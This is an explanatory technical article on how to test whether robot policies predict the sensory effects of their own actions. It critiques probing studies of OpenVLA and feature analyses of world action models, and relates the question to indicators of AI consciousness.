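# How to Test Whether a Robot Policy Predicts the Sensory Effects of Its Own Actions

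## What it means for a robot policy to predict its actions' effects

A robot policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that maps what a robot senses to the motor commands it sends next. Most recent policies also take an instruction in ordinary language. Engineers train a policy to complete tasks, such as picking up a cup or folding a shirt. A policy can do this well without predicting what its commands will change, because it can learn which movement goes with which scene. People do seem to make such predictions. Someone who pushes a glass across a table expects it to slide, and is slightly surprised if it stays put because somebody has glued it down. Finding out whether a given policy makes comparable predictions takes experiments that measure more than task success.

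Whether a policy predicts the effects of its actions matters to roboticists for practical reasons. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys a growing body of work that attributes the weaknesses of purely reactive policies, such as trouble with long tasks and errors that compound from step to step, partly to a lack of predictive structure. The question also matters to some consciousness researchers, who count a system's model of how its actions affect its own input among the signs of consciousness worth looking for.

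### Policies, action chunks and predicted futures

A robot arm clearing a table might be given the instruction "put the cup in the sink". At each decision, the policy receives an observation, which consists of camera images and readings of the arm's joints. It returns numbers that specify how far to move the hand, how to turn it and whether to close the gripper. Most current policies return a short sequence of these commands at once, called an action chunk, which here might cover the whole reach towards the cup's handle. Chunks keep the motion coherent and limit how much small errors compound. They also delay feedback, which matters for prediction. If the robot executes a whole chunk before running the policy again, images that arrive in the meantime don't affect the remaining commands. For example, if the cup slips from the gripper at the third command, the fourth stays the same.

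A vision-language-action model (VLA), such as RT-2, OpenVLA or π0, is a robot policy made by taking a vision-language model pretrained on large numbers of images and texts and training it further on recorded robot trajectories. This further training is mostly imitation, which adjusts the network's weights to make the demonstrator's next commands more probable at each moment of a demonstration. The objective doesn't reward predicting the next image, and a standard VLA doesn't output such a prediction. If a VLA does make one, it is in the hidden states, the activations between input and output, so researchers have looked for it there in OpenVLA.

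A world action model (WAM) is a policy trained to predict future observations as well as actions. To lift a cup, a WAM might produce the hand's movements and a few predicted images of the cup rising from the table. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) reserves the term for policies that couple action generation with observation prediction while the robot runs, although one of the four families it describes uses prediction only as an auxiliary task during training. The wider definition seems better here because it leaves open whether the predictions still matter after training, which should be tested.

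The images that a WAM outputs could come from several quite different things the network might have learned, so they don't by themselves show that it predicts the effects of its actions. Zhang and colleagues come close to saying that WAMs predict these effects and VLAs do not when they write that a WAM explicitly reasons about how actions transform the world, while a VLA maps observations directly to actions.

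### Four distributions

Here o is the current observation, a is an action, and o′ is the observation that follows. The instruction stays fixed, so it needs no symbol.

- The policy, p(a | o), gives the probability of each command in the current situation. With the cup on the table, a reach to the handle is likely and a wave at the ceiling is not.
- The forward model, p(o′ | o, a), gives the probable next observation for one particular command. If the hand closes here, the cup will be in it; if the hand closes five centimetres to the left, it will hold air.
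- The inverse model, p(a | o, o′), works backwards from two observations to the command that probably led from one to the other.
- The passive predictor, p(o′ | o), gives the probable next observation with no command specified.

Hou and colleagues treat all four as different queries of a single joint distribution, p(o′, a | o), over what the robot does next and what it senses next. The rule for joint probabilities splits that distribution into two factors:

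p(o′, a | o) = p(a | o) · p(o′ | o, a)

Summing both sides over every possible action removes a from the left-hand side and leaves the passive predictor:

p(o′ | o) = Σₐ p(a | o) · p(o′ | o, a)

So the passive predictor is the forward model averaged over actions, with each action weighted by how often the policy takes it. The same algebra holds when a is a whole chunk of actions and o′ is the images that follow it. Changing the policy therefore changes the correct passive prediction, even though the physics stays the same.

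Now suppose the policy always issues the same command a* when it observes o. The sum then has a single term, and p(o′ | o) equals p(o′ | o, a*). On data from this policy, a passive predictor and a forward model make identical forecasts with identical errors, no matter how much data is collected. The inverse model also becomes trivial, since it can output a* without using o′.

When the policy varies its actions, the command's value to a predictor can be measured exactly. If a predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the best forward model outscores the best passive predictor on average by the conditional mutual information between a and o′ given o, which is the number of bits the command adds to what the observation already reveals. Suppose a policy pushes a cup right nine times in ten and left once, and the cup always goes where the gripper pushes it.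 The best passive predictor gives a rightward push a probability of 0.9 and loses about 0.47 bits per push on average, while the forward model loses none. Training on such data therefore gives a network a modest incentive to use the command. That incentive can shrink to almost nothing when the demonstrations come from skilled operators who repeat one task in much the same way.

A video predictor trained on human demonstrations averages over the demonstrators' actions, which may differ from those of the policy that later runs the robot. Also, a conditional probability estimated from recordings is a correlation, and it equals the effect of the action only if whoever chose the action had no relevant information beyond o. Suppose operators pushed a cup gently whenever they knew it was full, but the camera could not see inside it. Gentle pushes would go with small movements in the recordings partly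 because full cups are heavy, so a model fitted to that data would underestimate how far a gentle push moves an empty cup. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the actions themselves instead of only analysing logs.

Some WAMs use a passive predictor. In the design Zhang and colleagues call imagine-then-execute, a video model generates future images from the current image and the instruction, and a separate inverse model or goal-conditioned policy then finds commands to match them. UniPi, an early system of this kind, generates a video of the task and recovers the actions by comparing adjacent frames. In the cup example, the video would show the cup moving to the sink. The video model is passive because it receives no motor commands, and it predicts a scene in which the task goes well. If the system were given a bad command, such as opening the gripper halfway to the sink, none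 of its components could generate an image of the broken cup.

Hou and colleagues would describe this video model more generously, because they count an instruction as a high-level action. That is reasonable for a survey of everything that helps robots act, but here it blurs the difference between predicting an outcome and being given it. An instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" names the outcome, so a predictor that responds with an image of a cup in a sink already had that outcome in its input. A motor command specifies only how the arm moves, so the predictor has to work out the consequence itself.

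### A cup on a line

A simple example illustrates these differences. A cup sits on a line, and a gripper can push it one unit right (+1), push it one unit left (−1) or leave it alone (0). When the table is still, the cup moves by exactly the amount of the push. The robot's policy always pushes right.

In this robot's experience, the action a is always +1, so a passive predictor trained on that experience learns that the cup moves +1. A forward model that has learned the true rule, "the cup moves by a", also predicts +1, so both models have zero error. If an experimenter then overrides the policy and commands a push to the left (a = −1), the cup moves −1. The forward model predicts −1, while the passive predictor still predicts +1.

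A predictor can take the action as an input without learning what the action does. Suppose the policy always pushes the cup with action a = +1. A network trained only on this policy's data could learn that the cup moves by a, that it moves by +1 whatever a is, or that it moves by a squared. All three rules fit the data perfectly, but the last two are wrong about every push to the left, and no test that keeps to the policy's usual behaviour will expose the error. In practice, a forward model needs training data with varied actions to learn what left pushes do.

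Now the cup sits on a conveyor belt that moves it +1 at each step. The table below gives the forecasts of a passive predictor trained on the always-right policy and a forward model trained on varied pushes. Both were trained only on a still tabletop.

| Command | Belt | Cup's actual movement | Passive forecast | Forward forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push right (+1) | still | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Push left (−1) | still | −1 | +1 | −1 |
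| No push (0) | moving +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Push right (+1) | moving +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

When the belt moves and the gripper doesn't push, the passive predictor is right only because it always predicts +1. The forward model is wrong, so scoring on accuracy alone would favor the passive predictor in this case. But the forward model's error shows how far the belt moved the cup. The model predicts only the movement the gripper causes, which is zero here, so the remaining +1 comes from the belt. The same subtraction works when the gripper pushes right on the moving belt. The cup moves +2, the push accounts for +1, and the remaining +1 comes from outside.

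If the forward model then learns about the belt and forecasts correctly in every case, no error is left to attribute to the belt. Separating the two causes now requires running the model twice, once with the actual command and once with no command. The no-command forecast is the external part, and the difference between the two forecasts is the part the robot caused. An accurate forward model therefore makes the separation possible but doesn't perform it by itself. Because the split depends on the comparison with doing nothing, its results can look odd at first. If the gripper clamps the cup while the belt slides underneath, the cup stays still, yet the robot's contribution is −1 because the belt would otherwise have moved the cup by +1.

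Animals face the same problem, since every movement of the eyes, head or body changes what they sense. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution that many species share, including relatively simple ones. When the brain issues a motor command, it also sends its sensory systems a copy of the command, or of the command's predicted sensory consequences. Biologists call this signal an efference copy or corollary discharge. The sensory systems use it to weaken or cancel the input expected from the movement, so what remains is more likely to reflect something happening outside. Disruptions of this process may contribute to disorders in which people fail to recognise that they caused an outcome, or believe they caused events they had no part in.

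The biology suggests checking a robot's design before running any experiments. A policy of the form p(a | o), which receives the current observation and keeps no memory, cannot store a prediction until the observation that would confirm or refute it arrives. Unless the observation includes some trace of the last command, the policy also has no record of what it just did. Joint readings provide a partial trace. Experiments on robot self-recognition test questions such as whether a policy uses that trace.

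Pezzulo and colleagues also criticize the training of current VLAs as largely passive, meaning that people select the training data, whereas animals gather their own by acting. This differs from the sense of "passive" in "passive predictor". A robot can still learn a forward model from such data if the data records the commands and the commands vary enough in similar situations. A robot that gathers all its own experience but always pushes right will learn no more about left pushes than the toy policy did.

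### Four questions to ask of a policy

The claim that a policy predicts the effects of its actions combines four claims that need different tests. The first is that the policy's hidden states *encode* the future, meaning that information about it can be read from them. Experimenters usually test this with a probe, a small model trained to recover some quantity, such as the cup's next position, from those states. A probe can succeed even if the network never computes a forecast. In the toy world, the cup's next position is its current position plus one, so a probe on any network that represents the current position can learn to add the one itself. The hidden states also determine the policy's command, so they carry whatever information the command gives about the future.

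A prediction is *action-dependent* if it changes correctly when the action changes. A predicted image can change with the action input and still be wrong about where the cup goes. The test is an intervention that holds the observation fixed, substitutes a different action, and compares the new prediction with what that action would have done. The passive predictor in the toy world fails this test, and so does the rule "the cup moves by a squared" when the substitute is a push to the left.

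A policy might contain a perfect forward model without using it, meaning that its choice of action does not depend on the model's predictions. Hou and colleagues describe Cosmos Policy, which generates actions, future states and estimates of value in one network. In direct mode, the robot needs only the actions. In planning mode, the predicted states and values can be used to rank candidate movements before the robot commits to one. The weights are the same in both modes, but the choice of action depends on the forecast only in planning mode. Hou and colleagues also list Fast-WAM, which learns from video during training but skips video generation at test time. Learning to predict may have improved its weights, but that does not mean the running policy uses a forecast.

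A policy can also use a prediction that does not depend on its actions. An imagine-then-execute system, for example, derives its commands from a generated video, but the video model takes no command as input. Each of the four questions therefore needs its own answer, because a yes to a later one does not guarantee a yes to the earlier ones.

The last question is whether the policy attributes change, meaning that it treats a change it caused differently from an identical change it did not cause. In the toy world, the cup moves +1 when the robot pushes it on a still table, and also when the robot does nothing and the belt runs. A robot could choose its pushes by carefully comparing forecasts and still fail to distinguish these cases if, after each step, it takes a new image, finds the cup and plans again without considering what moved it. That design works well for many tasks. A policy that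 does distinguish the cases may still not be forecasting. It might respond differently only because its gripper is visible next to the cup in one case and not in the other.

### Why consciousness researchers care

One way to assess whether an AI system might be conscious is to check it for properties that scientific theories tie to consciousness. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), by Butlin, Long and colleagues, treats these properties as indicators, which inform degrees of belief about whether particular systems are conscious. Their 2023 list, reprinted in McClelland's *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024), has fourteen indicators. One of them, embodiment, requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and to use that model in perception or control.

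The reasoning behind it is based on the idea of a perspective. A moving creature's sensory input changes both when the world changes and when the creature moves. To tell these apart, the creature must track its own movements and learn how they affect its senses. Some philosophers and neuroscientists hold that this is part of what it takes to have a point of view at all. The phrase about systematic effects excludes easy cases, such as a Go program that searches through possible moves. The program also models what follows from its outputs, but its next input depends on an opponent, and nothing in the game resembles the regular way a whole image shifts when a camera turns.

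The four questions match this indicator quite closely. A model of how outputs affect inputs has to be action-dependent, and the clause about perception or control requires the policy to use that model. A successful probe alone doesn't meet either requirement. Attribution is one way to use the model in perception, but using it in control is enough, so a robot that plans with a good forward model could meet the indicator without ever distinguishing its own pushes from the belt's.

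Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues set a more demanding standard in their framework *From cacophony to hierarchy* (September 2026). To assess mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, they look for evidence that a system distinguishes things using practical knowledge of how they respond to handling, predicts how its own movements will change what it senses, and registers surprise when the usual relations break down. Prediction error, the difference between the predicted and the received observation, is a measurable counterpart of this surprise. They add that sensorimotor coupling in existing robots is often impoverished.

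The two proposals also locate their indicators in different places. The embodiment indicator concerns a model inside the system, so on a plain reading a policy that controls a simulated arm could have one. Chandaria and colleagues place theirs at a level of description that covers the organism and its environment together, and they hold that nobody can assess it by examining the system alone. They doubt that a simulation would suffice for a related indicator at that level, the constraints that a physical environment imposes. Researchers run many robot tests in simulators, so this disagreement affects how much weight some of the evidence deserves.

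Neither group treats its indicators as proof. Chandaria and colleagues say theirs are not necessary conditions for consciousness, and that finding one should raise credence only for someone who already gives weight to the view that consciousness depends on the coupling of organism and environment. Their illustrative calculations for current language models range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8 depending on the assumptions, and they warn against reading that range as an empirical estimate. A result raises credence to the extent that it is more likely to come from a conscious system than from one that is not, so a test that a trivial shortcut can pass should raise it very little.

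Careful evidence matters for a practical reason. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility, well short of certainty, that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for these traits. They see serious harm both in neglecting a system that matters morally and in caring for one that does not.

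McClelland thinks the indicators cannot support even a cautious verdict on the systems that would matter most. He imagines a future AI, built on the same principles as today's, that has every indicator on the list. He argues that no existing theory explains why a given state should be conscious instead of doing its job unconsciously. The theories do have evidence from humans, which supports careful inferences about other organisms. But that evidence cannot show whether a machine has the indicators because it is conscious or mirrors the processes found in conscious organisms without any experience. He concludes that we should remain agnostic even about a system that has every indicator.

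McClelland and the indicator researchers disagree about whether evidence from living things applies to silicon systems. Butlin, Long and colleagues apply it to AI because they work from theories on which the right computation is what matters for consciousness. McClelland replies that the research behind those theories did not test that assumption outside organisms. No experiment on a robot's forward model bears on this dispute. McClelland thinks the doubts about consciousness in current AI are well founded, though, so his agnosticism does not extend to it. Passing all the tests above would show only that a robot policy meets one of the fourteen indicators.

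## Reading future scene changes from OpenVLA's hidden states

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) used probes to test whether OpenVLA's hidden states encode future scene changes. They conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model, which is a stronger claim than the one they tested.

### What the probes had to predict

OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, and its developers trained it by imitation on Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of robot recordings. Molinari and colleagues probed it on episodes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects on instruction. LIBERO has four main suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial suite rearranges the same objects, Object changes the objects, Goal keeps the scene and changes the instruction, and Long has tasks with several steps. The researchers took 100 episodes from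 each suite, for a total of 66,931 time steps.

Earlier researchers had recovered the state of the board from the hidden states of a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The same test would show very little about OpenVLA, because the model receives the scene as an image. A probe that predicts the next scene could also score well by copying the current one, since one command barely changes the picture. Molinari and colleagues therefore trained their probes to predict the change in the scene.

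At each time step t, OpenVLA's vision encoder turns the camera image into a grid of vectors, one for each small patch. Averaging these vectors gives a single vector e_t, the scene embedding. Two kinds of probe were trained to predict Δe = e_{t+K} − e_t, the change in that embedding after K steps, for K = 1, 3, 10 and 30. Their input comes from the hidden states at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30, averaged over positions to give a vector h_t of 4,096 numbers for each layer. One kind of probe is linear, so it can only form weighted sums of its inputs. The other is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can also learn curved relationships and combinations of inputs.

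The score is R², the share of variance in the scene change that a probe explains. A probe that always guesses the average change scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 1.

A good score might come mostly from the probe's own learning rather than from OpenVLA. As a control, the same kinds of probe were trained on the raw scene embedding e_t. If a probe can work out the change from the scene alone, it should do as well with e_t as with h_t. Any advantage for h_t should come from OpenVLA's processing.

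### Results and the authors' conclusion

The best probe for each suite and horizon reached these scores on test data:

| Suite | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The best probe on hidden states beat the best probe on embeddings in every suite and at every horizon, usually without overlapping error bars. Scores were best at layer 7 for one step ahead, and at layers 15 and 22 for ten and thirty steps ahead. Layer 30, near the output, did worse. Extending the horizon beyond 30 steps brought no significant gain, and scores fell after about 100. Adding hidden states from earlier steps didn't help either.

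Linear probes did at least as well as MLP probes. In 48 comparisons, the linear probe was better in 13 at the 95% confidence level, the MLP was better in none, and the rest were ties. The paper treats this as some evidence that OpenVLA represents scene changes linearly, but notes that 400 episodes may be too few for the larger MLP probes.

The paper checks significance with permutation tests, which shuffle the targets at random, retrain the probe and measure its score again. Of 128 combinations of layer, probe type, suite and horizon, 123 had a positive R², and all 123 beat their shuffled versions at p < 0.01. These p-values are probably too optimistic, because shuffling single steps treats the targets as independent, while two neighbouring targets at K = 30 share 29 of their 30 steps. The error bars have a milder version of the same problem. They come from resampling blocks of consecutive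 steps, which is the right idea, but the block length is the cube root of the sample size. For the test portion of an average suite that is about 13 steps, less than half of the overlap. An R² of 0.67 is still no accident, but the margin over the baseline is less certain than the error bars suggest.

The comparison also favours the hidden states in another way. It sets the best probe on embeddings against the best probe on hidden states, with or without embeddings, from any of four layers. Twelve of the sixteen winning probes are labelled "joint", which appears to mean that they had both inputs. A probe given both inputs should rarely do worse than one given only embeddings, and choosing the best of many probes raises the score a little by chance.

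Molinari and colleagues ran the same analysis on an early checkpoint of OpenVLA and on versions fine-tuned on each LIBERO suite. The early checkpoint showed little evidence of a world model, and its embeddings sometimes predicted better than its hidden states. In the fine-tuned versions, the hidden states often predicted better, but by a smaller margin than in OpenVLA itself. They conclude that broad pretraining matters most. This fits slightly awkwardly with the idea that the world model helps the policy act, because fine-tuning on LIBERO is what adapts the policy to these tasks. The comparison may also be uneven. If each model's probes predict changes in that model's own embeddings, as the method implies, a lower R² could mean only that the model's target is noisier.

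The researchers write that OpenVLA "develops an implicit world model for predicting future state transitions" through policy-based reinforcement learning, in which they include imitation. They conclude that this blurs the line between systems that learn a model of their environment and those that learn only what to do. They also say that the embedding baseline establishes a causal link between the network's computations and the world model, but it can't, because the experiment never changes anything inside the network. The baseline shows that the hidden states are a better input for a probe than the raw embeddings, a result that several ordinary facts could explain.

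### A probe can supply the physics itself

OpenVLA's hidden states carry information about the upcoming command. A probe trained on thousands of examples can learn by itself how the arm and the image change after each command.

A linear probe can predict changes in the scene even when the network does not. Suppose the change is a single number equal to 0.5a plus noise, where a is the coming command, a has variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25. Suppose also that the hidden state contains a and nothing else about the future. The command contributes 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 to the variance of the change, so the total variance is 0.5. The probe will learn to multiply a by 0.5, which leaves only the noise unexplained, and its R² will be 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The real probes reached about the same R² on the Long and Goal suites thirty steps ahead. In this example, the factor 0.5 comes from the physics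 and the probe learned it from the recordings, so the probe is in effect the forward model.

The embedding baseline wouldn't expose this. Suppose a probe can read part of the command, with variance 0.6, from the raw embedding, while the rest, with variance 0.4, becomes readable only after further processing. The baseline probe then explains a variance of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, for an R² of 0.3, while the probe on hidden states still gets 0.5. The hidden states clearly beat the baseline, and shuffled targets give an R² of zero, even though the network doesn't predict any consequence of its actions.

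It is uncertain whether OpenVLA encodes its coming command in a form that a linear probe can read. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear readout separates action-relevant features poorly in OpenVLA, in contrast to the VLA π0.5. But the arm's position, the gripper's state and the stage of the task all correlate with particular movements, so reading any of them would raise the probe's score even without the exact command.

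There is good evidence from other policies that hidden states can hold something like a planned route. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded π0.5's hidden states during one task and injected them while the robot faced a different scene. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm followed the trajectory of the recorded task. The effect was much weaker in two other policies, at 52% and 57%. On a physical arm, the researchers moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording, and the arm still released at the recorded position in all 50 trials. A probe on hidden states like these could forecast the arm's path very well and still be wrong about the object, because it would be reading where the arm is going to go.

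Molinari and colleagues used the same 400 episodes from the LIBERO dataset for OpenVLA, the early checkpoint and the fine-tuned versions, which suggests that the episodes are recorded demonstrations. If so, OpenVLA never controlled the arm in this experiment. The demonstrator's commands changed the scene, and those changes would reflect OpenVLA's own commands only where the two happened to agree. The probes would then show that OpenVLA's hidden states help to predict what a demonstrator will do to the scene, but not that they help to predict the effects of OpenVLA's own actions.

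The rise in R² with the horizon supports the same conclusion. OpenVLA issues one command per time step, so the scene change over thirty steps depends on thirty commands, of which OpenVLA has computed only the first. The probes therefore score highest at the horizons where the current command matters least, and their success there must come largely from patterns in how such episodes usually continue.

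Molinari and colleagues attribute the rise to noise. They measured the noise in the scene changes with a technique that engineers use on gyroscopes, and found that noise dominates one step ahead while the signal grows with the horizon. That is plausible, and the toy example reproduces the rise. If the arm keeps moving the same way for K steps, the signal becomes 0.5Ka, with variance 0.25K², while independent noise adds up to a variance of only 0.25K. R² is then K / (K + 1), which is 0.5 at one step, 0.75 at three, 0.91 at ten and 0.97 at thirty. The measured scores climb more slowly, as they would if the arm changed direction along the way. This explanation works equally well whether or not the network has a world model.

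### The theorem leaves the action out

The authors also offer a mathematical argument that future scenes should be recoverable from a policy's hidden states. It starts from a fixed policy and writes the scene embedding as a system that evolves on its own:

e_{t+1} = F(e_t)

The action doesn't appear in this equation because the policy determines it from the embedding. If the policy always outputs the command π(e) for the embedding e, and the physics turns an embedding e and a command a into the next embedding G(e, a), then F(e) = G(e, π(e)). Two worlds with different physics can therefore have the same F, as with the cup that the robot only ever pushes right.

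The theorem then treats the hidden states as functions of e_t and considers a linear rule fitted to predict their values K steps later. Under several assumptions, the error of this fit shrinks to zero as the amount of data and the number of functions both grow without limit. The proof relies on a result about Koopman operators, which describe a nonlinear system through linear rules for quantities measured on it. It shows that a regression can predict the future of a closed loop from a rich enough set of functions of the present. These functions don't have to come from a trained policy, as any that met the assumptions would do, and the authors call the policy's hidden states a "pragmatic heuristic". They also observe that under a fixed policy, predictions made with and without a model converge.

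The assumptions fit the experiment only loosely. The theorem assumes a system that runs indefinitely and eventually visits all its typical states, but a LIBERO episode ends when the task does. It also assumes that the next averaged embedding depends only on the current one, but averaging over patches loses much of the information about where things are, and the instruction also affects what happens next. Even if every assumption held, the theorem would support only a passive predictor.

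This matters for the safety check that Molinari and colleagues propose, in which a probe predicts the scene change from OpenVLA's hidden states, a second tool translates that change into features a person can understand, and the person approves or vetoes the command. The commands that most need a veto are unusual. A probe that learned how ordinary episodes continue was trained on few of them, and may well predict an ordinary outcome.

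### What the baseline could see

The baseline probes received only the average of the image embeddings. The vision encoder produces these embeddings before the language part of the network processes any text, so these probes could not use the instruction.

Whether the hidden states could use the instruction depends on which positions were averaged. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenVLA as processing image patches first and then the prompt containing the instruction, with each position able to draw only on earlier ones. Molinari and colleagues write that they averaged over token positions and specify image patches in brackets. If they averaged only the image patches, those hidden states could not have used the instruction.

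If the average covers only image patches, the comparison is fair in one respect, because neither the hidden states nor the baseline can contain the instruction. OpenVLA processes the image before the instruction and generates its command last, so for a given image, the states at the image positions are identical whether the instruction is "put the cup in the sink" or "push the cup off the table". A scene change read from those states therefore can't be a prediction of what the chosen command will do. At best it is a forecast averaged over the instructions that usually go with such an image.

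If the average included the prompt positions, the hidden states could contain information about the instruction that the embedding baseline lacks. The instruction is a strong clue about where the arm will go, especially in the Goal suite, where the scene is always the same. Grant and colleagues found that linear probes easily decode the instruction from the hidden states of the five VLAs they studied, one of which is a later variant of OpenVLA. The hidden states might then outperform the embeddings only because they contain information about the task.

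Shi and colleagues' results suggest that OpenVLA's commands depend heavily on the prompt positions. When they blocked attention from the action outputs to the text, success on the four suites fell from between 58% and 75.5% to zero. Blocking attention from the action outputs to the image did less damage, and success was still 44% on Spatial and 32.5% on Object, though only 1% on Long. So an average over image patches would leave out most of the information that OpenVLA needs to produce a command.

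Averaging could favour the hidden states even with no text involved. Suppose an image has two patches, one showing the gripper and the other showing bare table. If the raw embeddings record only what is in each patch, their average is the same whether the gripper is on the left or the right. A few layers into the network, each patch's vector may also record where the patch is, so the average would differ between the two cases. A probe on the hidden states could then locate the gripper when a probe on the embeddings couldn't, and knowing the gripper's position helps a lot in predicting its next movement. Real embeddings do carry some information about position, so the effect would be weaker than in this example but would still favour the hidden states.

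Averaging can also discard information that matters for control. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's hidden states at 50 action positions with a reconstruction of their average. The reconstruction error was 5% or less, yet average success across the four LIBERO suites fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because the averaged version no longer distinguished between approaching an object, handling it, and finishing the task. The averaged scene change that OpenVLA's probes predict could also omit details that matter for control. Much of the change in a LIBERO image probably comes from the arm, so a probe could reach an R² of 0.6 while wrongly predicting what happens to the cup.

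### Controls that would narrow the claim

The obvious control is to give a probe the inputs that could explain the score even if the network forecasts nothing, then test whether adding the hidden states improves the score.

| Extra input to the control probe | What it could explain |
|---|---|
| The command OpenVLA emitted, and the one the robot executed | The arm moves as commanded |
| The instruction | Which object the arm will go to |
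| Joint readings and gripper state | Where the arm can be next, and whether it holds something |
| Time step in the episode | The usual stage of the task |

If a probe with all of these inputs reaches an R² of 0.60 and adding the hidden states raises it to 0.61, most of the original 0.62 came from information about the arm and the routine. The probe should receive the emitted and executed commands as separate inputs, because they can differ in recorded demonstrations.

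The experiment also lacks a control with held-out tasks. A probe that has learned the usual route for each of ten tasks can score well on new episodes of those tasks. Its score should drop more on unseen tasks than the score of a probe that reads a general forecast. The paper describes the split only as chronological, with the first 70% of the data for training and the last 15% for testing. If the recordings were in task order, the test set would hold one or two new tasks and be fairly demanding. If the tasks were mixed, the probe had already seen every test task in training.

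Control labels test how much a probe can learn by itself. The experimenter invents labels that are unrelated to the question but that a probe could still learn from its input. Here, each task and stage could get its own random "scene change", kept the same across training and test. If the probe predicts these invented changes as well as the real ones, its score on the real ones is weak evidence of forecasting. This test is harder to pass than the permutation test, in which shuffling leaves nothing to learn, so almost any probe on almost any informative input will pass. The problem first came up in research on language models, and Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review of probing classifiers covers this remedy. Molinari and colleagues cite the review for its warning that probes are correlational.

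Controls like these are limited because OpenVLA computes its hidden states from the image and the instruction, so the hidden states can't contain information that those two inputs lack. A powerful enough probe with the full image, the instruction and the command would gain nothing from the hidden states, even if the network had an excellent forward model. A probe can show that the network has already done some of the computation, leaving the answer in a form that a weak probe can use.

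Changes that depend on a combination of facts are a good test of whether the network has already worked out an action's effect. Suppose the gripper holds a cup half the time, and the cup moves by the commanded amount a when held and stays put otherwise. A linear probe that gets a and whether the cup is held as separate inputs can't multiply them, so it can do no better than predict 0.5a, which gives an R² of 0.5. If a linear probe on hidden states scores well above 0.5 for the cup's movement, the network has probably combined the two already. An MLP probe could do the multiplication itself, so this test needs a linear probe. Molinari and colleagues' finding that linear probes do at least as well as MLPs would be encouraging if their target depended on such a combination. An averaged scene change dominated by the arm probably doesn't, since the arm moves roughly in proportion to the command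 whether or not it holds anything.

### Sorting features into memorised, reactive and predictive

Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, used sparse autoencoders to examine seven policies. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. At any moment, each feature is either inactive or active with some strength. They sorted the features into three types. Memorised features are active only in a few particular episodes or layouts. Reactive features track what is happening now, such as a grasp, across many episodes. Predictive features give evidence about a future state or action.

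OpenVLA wasn't among the seven models tested. On LIBERO, between 0.3% and 1.2% of active features were predictive in the three VLAs (π0, π0.5 and X-VLA). The four WAMs had more. Among the features that encode each model's imagined future, 53.2% were predictive in LingBot-VA, which generates a future before choosing actions, compared with 16.9% in VLA-JEPA, 7.3% in Fast-WAM and 5.9% in Cosmos Policy.

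These shares come from a classifier trained on hand labels for 315 features, 45 from each model. Only 18 of those features have the firm label "predictive", and all 18 are in WAMs. The classifier agreed with 90.5% of the hand labels in cross-validation, but with so few predictive examples, it could miss most of them and still score close to that. A second score, which gives the three types equal weight, was 0.859, so the classifier did learn something about the rare type. Still, 18 examples are a small basis for labelling tens of thousands of features.

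The measure with the most influence on the predictive label is the Future Consistency Score. Each feature j has a direction d_j in the network's hidden space. Whenever the feature is active, the score compares that direction with the hidden states y that the network reaches over the next H steps:

FCS_j = average, over steps t where j is active, of max_{1≤δ≤H} cos(d_j, y_{t+δ})

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. The paper's appendix defines the score differently, averaging over all H future steps instead of taking the maximum and giving more weight to moments when the feature is strongly active. A VLA has no imagined future, so the authors compare its current features with the states that actually followed, and they warn that the result is only a correlation in time.

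A feature that merely persists in a slowly changing scene would score high on either definition. Suppose a feature represents a red bowl that stays on the table throughout. While the feature is active, its direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the current hidden state, and because the scene changes slowly, the cosine falls by only 1% per step. Over the next ten steps, the maximum is 0.297 and the average is 0.284, even though the feature doesn't predict what will happen. A feature that does predict might have a cosine of 0 with the next four states and 0.3 with the six after that. Its maximum is 0.30, almost the same as the bowl feature's, but its average is 0.18, so the appendix's definition, which uses the average, would score the bowl feature higher.

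The obvious fix is to compute the same score for past states and subtract it. Mai and colleagues considered this contrast but did not run it across all their models. In Fast-WAM's imagined-future features, random directions, shuffled time steps and shuffled episodes all gave clearly lower scores than the real pairing, so these features are related to nearby states in the same episode. Reversing time barely lowered the score. Persistence would produce this result if the reversal pairs each moment with its past, since a bowl that will be there in a second was also there a second ago. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that their controls do not establish a direction in time.

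The classifier also uses persistence directly. How long a feature stays active once it fires counts more towards the predictive label than any other measure except the Future Consistency Score. How well the feature predicts the coming actions counts slightly against the predictive label and strongly towards "reactive". LingBot-VA has the largest share of predictive features, 53%, but its average Future Consistency Score is −0.006, the lowest of the seven models. Its features stand out for appearing in 93% of episodes and staying active for long stretches. These are averages over all its features, so the ones labelled predictive may have higher scores, but much of the 53% could come from features that simply stay active. π0's features last even longer on average, but they occur in few episodes, and the classifier mostly labels such features memorised.

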